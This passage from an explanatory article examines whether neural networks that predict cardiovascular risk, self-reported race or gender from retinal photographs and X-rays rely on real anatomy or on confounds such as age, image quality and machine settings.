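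*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) examines whether gender and age affect how well a network predicts a patient's cardiovascular risk factors. A real signal for one task can be a shortcut for another. Poplin and colleagues predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, but a patient's age alone gave 0.66. A network that had learned only to estimate age from the retina could therefore predict these events almost as well.

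### Self-reported race from X-rays

Race raises the same concern, because a network that can recognize a patient's race could use it as a shortcut in diagnosis. *Reading Race* (2021), a preprint by Gichoya and colleagues, reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, although clinical experts could not. The networks could also do this in external tests and on cropped, noisy and degraded images. In the 2022 journal version, the AUC for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

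Gichoya and colleagues tested possible confounds one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. A classifier that combined these two cues perfectly would score only about 0.62, even if they were independent. Reaching an AUC of 0.91 would take about 23 independent cues as strong as disease.

To test whether bone density explained how the networks predicted race from X-rays, researchers capped the brightness of the brightest pixels, where dense bone appears. The networks still predicted race well. When the researchers lowered the resolution, performance eventually fell, but it stayed above chance even on very coarse images.

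These results make it unlikely that body build, disease or bone density is the main explanation, but they don't rule out a confound that nobody had listed. A cue that survives cropping, noise and low resolution must be spread over much of the picture. Some anatomical differences might be spread out this way, but the effects of a machine's settings are too. In the pneumonia data, Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

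In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) analyzed two widely used collections of chest X-rays and found that the way a picture was taken and processed influenced networks' predictions of race, partly because of differences already present in the clinical data. Correcting for these differences reduced a known bias in which diagnostic networks missed disease more often in some groups of patients.

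An external test could miss a cue like this if several hospitals tend to X-ray Black and white patients under different conditions. But Lotter's results don't show that settings explain the whole prediction, and as of 2026 it is still unclear how much comes from the settings and how much from the body.

### Why the retina result is stronger than the iris result

The table compares the three cases. The AUCs for faces are for one photograph per person.

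| Prediction | AUC first reported | Confounds tested | AUC in later tests or after controls | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation from faces | 0.81 (men), 0.71 (women) | Facial hair, expression, lighting, background | 0.66 to 0.68 (men), 0.70 to 0.77 (women) | Does face shape contribute? |
| Gender from retinas | 0.97 | Camera, disease, poor image quality (each in part) | 0.80 to 0.93 | Which features are responsible? |
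| Race from X-rays | 0.91 to 0.99 | Body build, disease, bone density, resolution, machine settings | Still high after most single controls | How much comes from machine settings? |

Independent replication does little to distinguish the retina result from the face and iris results, because a confound that is common everywhere replicates as well as a real signal does. Two other researchers replicated the face result, and a classifier trained on eye photographs from West Virginia also worked on photographs taken at Notre Dame.

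The way the camera takes the picture is a better reason for confidence. Mascara darkens lashes that hang in front of the iris, whereas a retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, past the lashes. A lid or lash can still cast a shadow near the edge of the picture, so grooming could occasionally leave a trace. But by the eyeshadow formula, a yes-or-no cue that never appears in men would have to be visible in 94 percent of women's photographs to give an AUC of 0.97, and shadows from mascara can't be that common.

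Age is a possible confound, because Poplin and colleagues could estimate it from the retina to within about three years. If the men in the data were older than the women, a model could use age to predict gender. But if ages in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a one-year difference in average age in UK Biobank would give an AUC of only about 0.53. An AUC of 0.97 would require a difference of about 13 years, which isn't plausible for volunteers who were all between 40 and 69.

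The camera model can't explain the UK Biobank result either, since UK Biobank used only one. Individual machines may have differed slightly, but that would help a network only if men and women tended to be photographed on different machines. EyePACS used several camera models, so a link between camera and gender is possible there, although it would have to be very strong to produce the same AUC.

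Image quality is harder to rule out as a confound. Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had judged too poor to use, and it was still right 77 percent of the time. If the network had treated poor quality as a sign of one gender, it should have done little better than guessing on a set in which every picture was poor. But the result also suggests that part of the signal doesn't depend on clearly visible anatomy. Korot and colleagues propose that it comes from variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. Those could come from the retina, but also from the width of the pupil or the amount of light that gets past the lids.

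Researchers could test this by training a classifier only on simple measures of brightness, color and sharpness, or on retinal photographs shrunk to a few pixels. A score near 0.5 would rule out coarse image quality as an explanation, while a high score would leave open whether the difference came from the eye or the photograph. Munk's OCT results make a purely photographic cue less likely, because the scans measure depth and don't record color. But OCT scans also vary in quality, so image quality could still explain the results.

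The retina also has better candidates for a real signal than the iris does. The blood vessel measurements correspond to about 71 percent accuracy, whereas the known difference in Fuchs' crypts could give at most 57 to 59 percent for the iris. And there is no result for the retina like Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's masking experiment, in which removing a suspected confound brought a network's accuracy close to chance.

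People whose recorded gender differs from their genetic sex could help separate the effects of anatomy from those of behavior. Korot and colleagues' test data included one photograph of such a person, and the network's prediction matched the genetic sex. One photograph is far too little evidence, and the mismatch could have been a clerical error. But UK Biobank has both genetic data and retinal photographs, so researchers could check whether the pattern holds in more cases.
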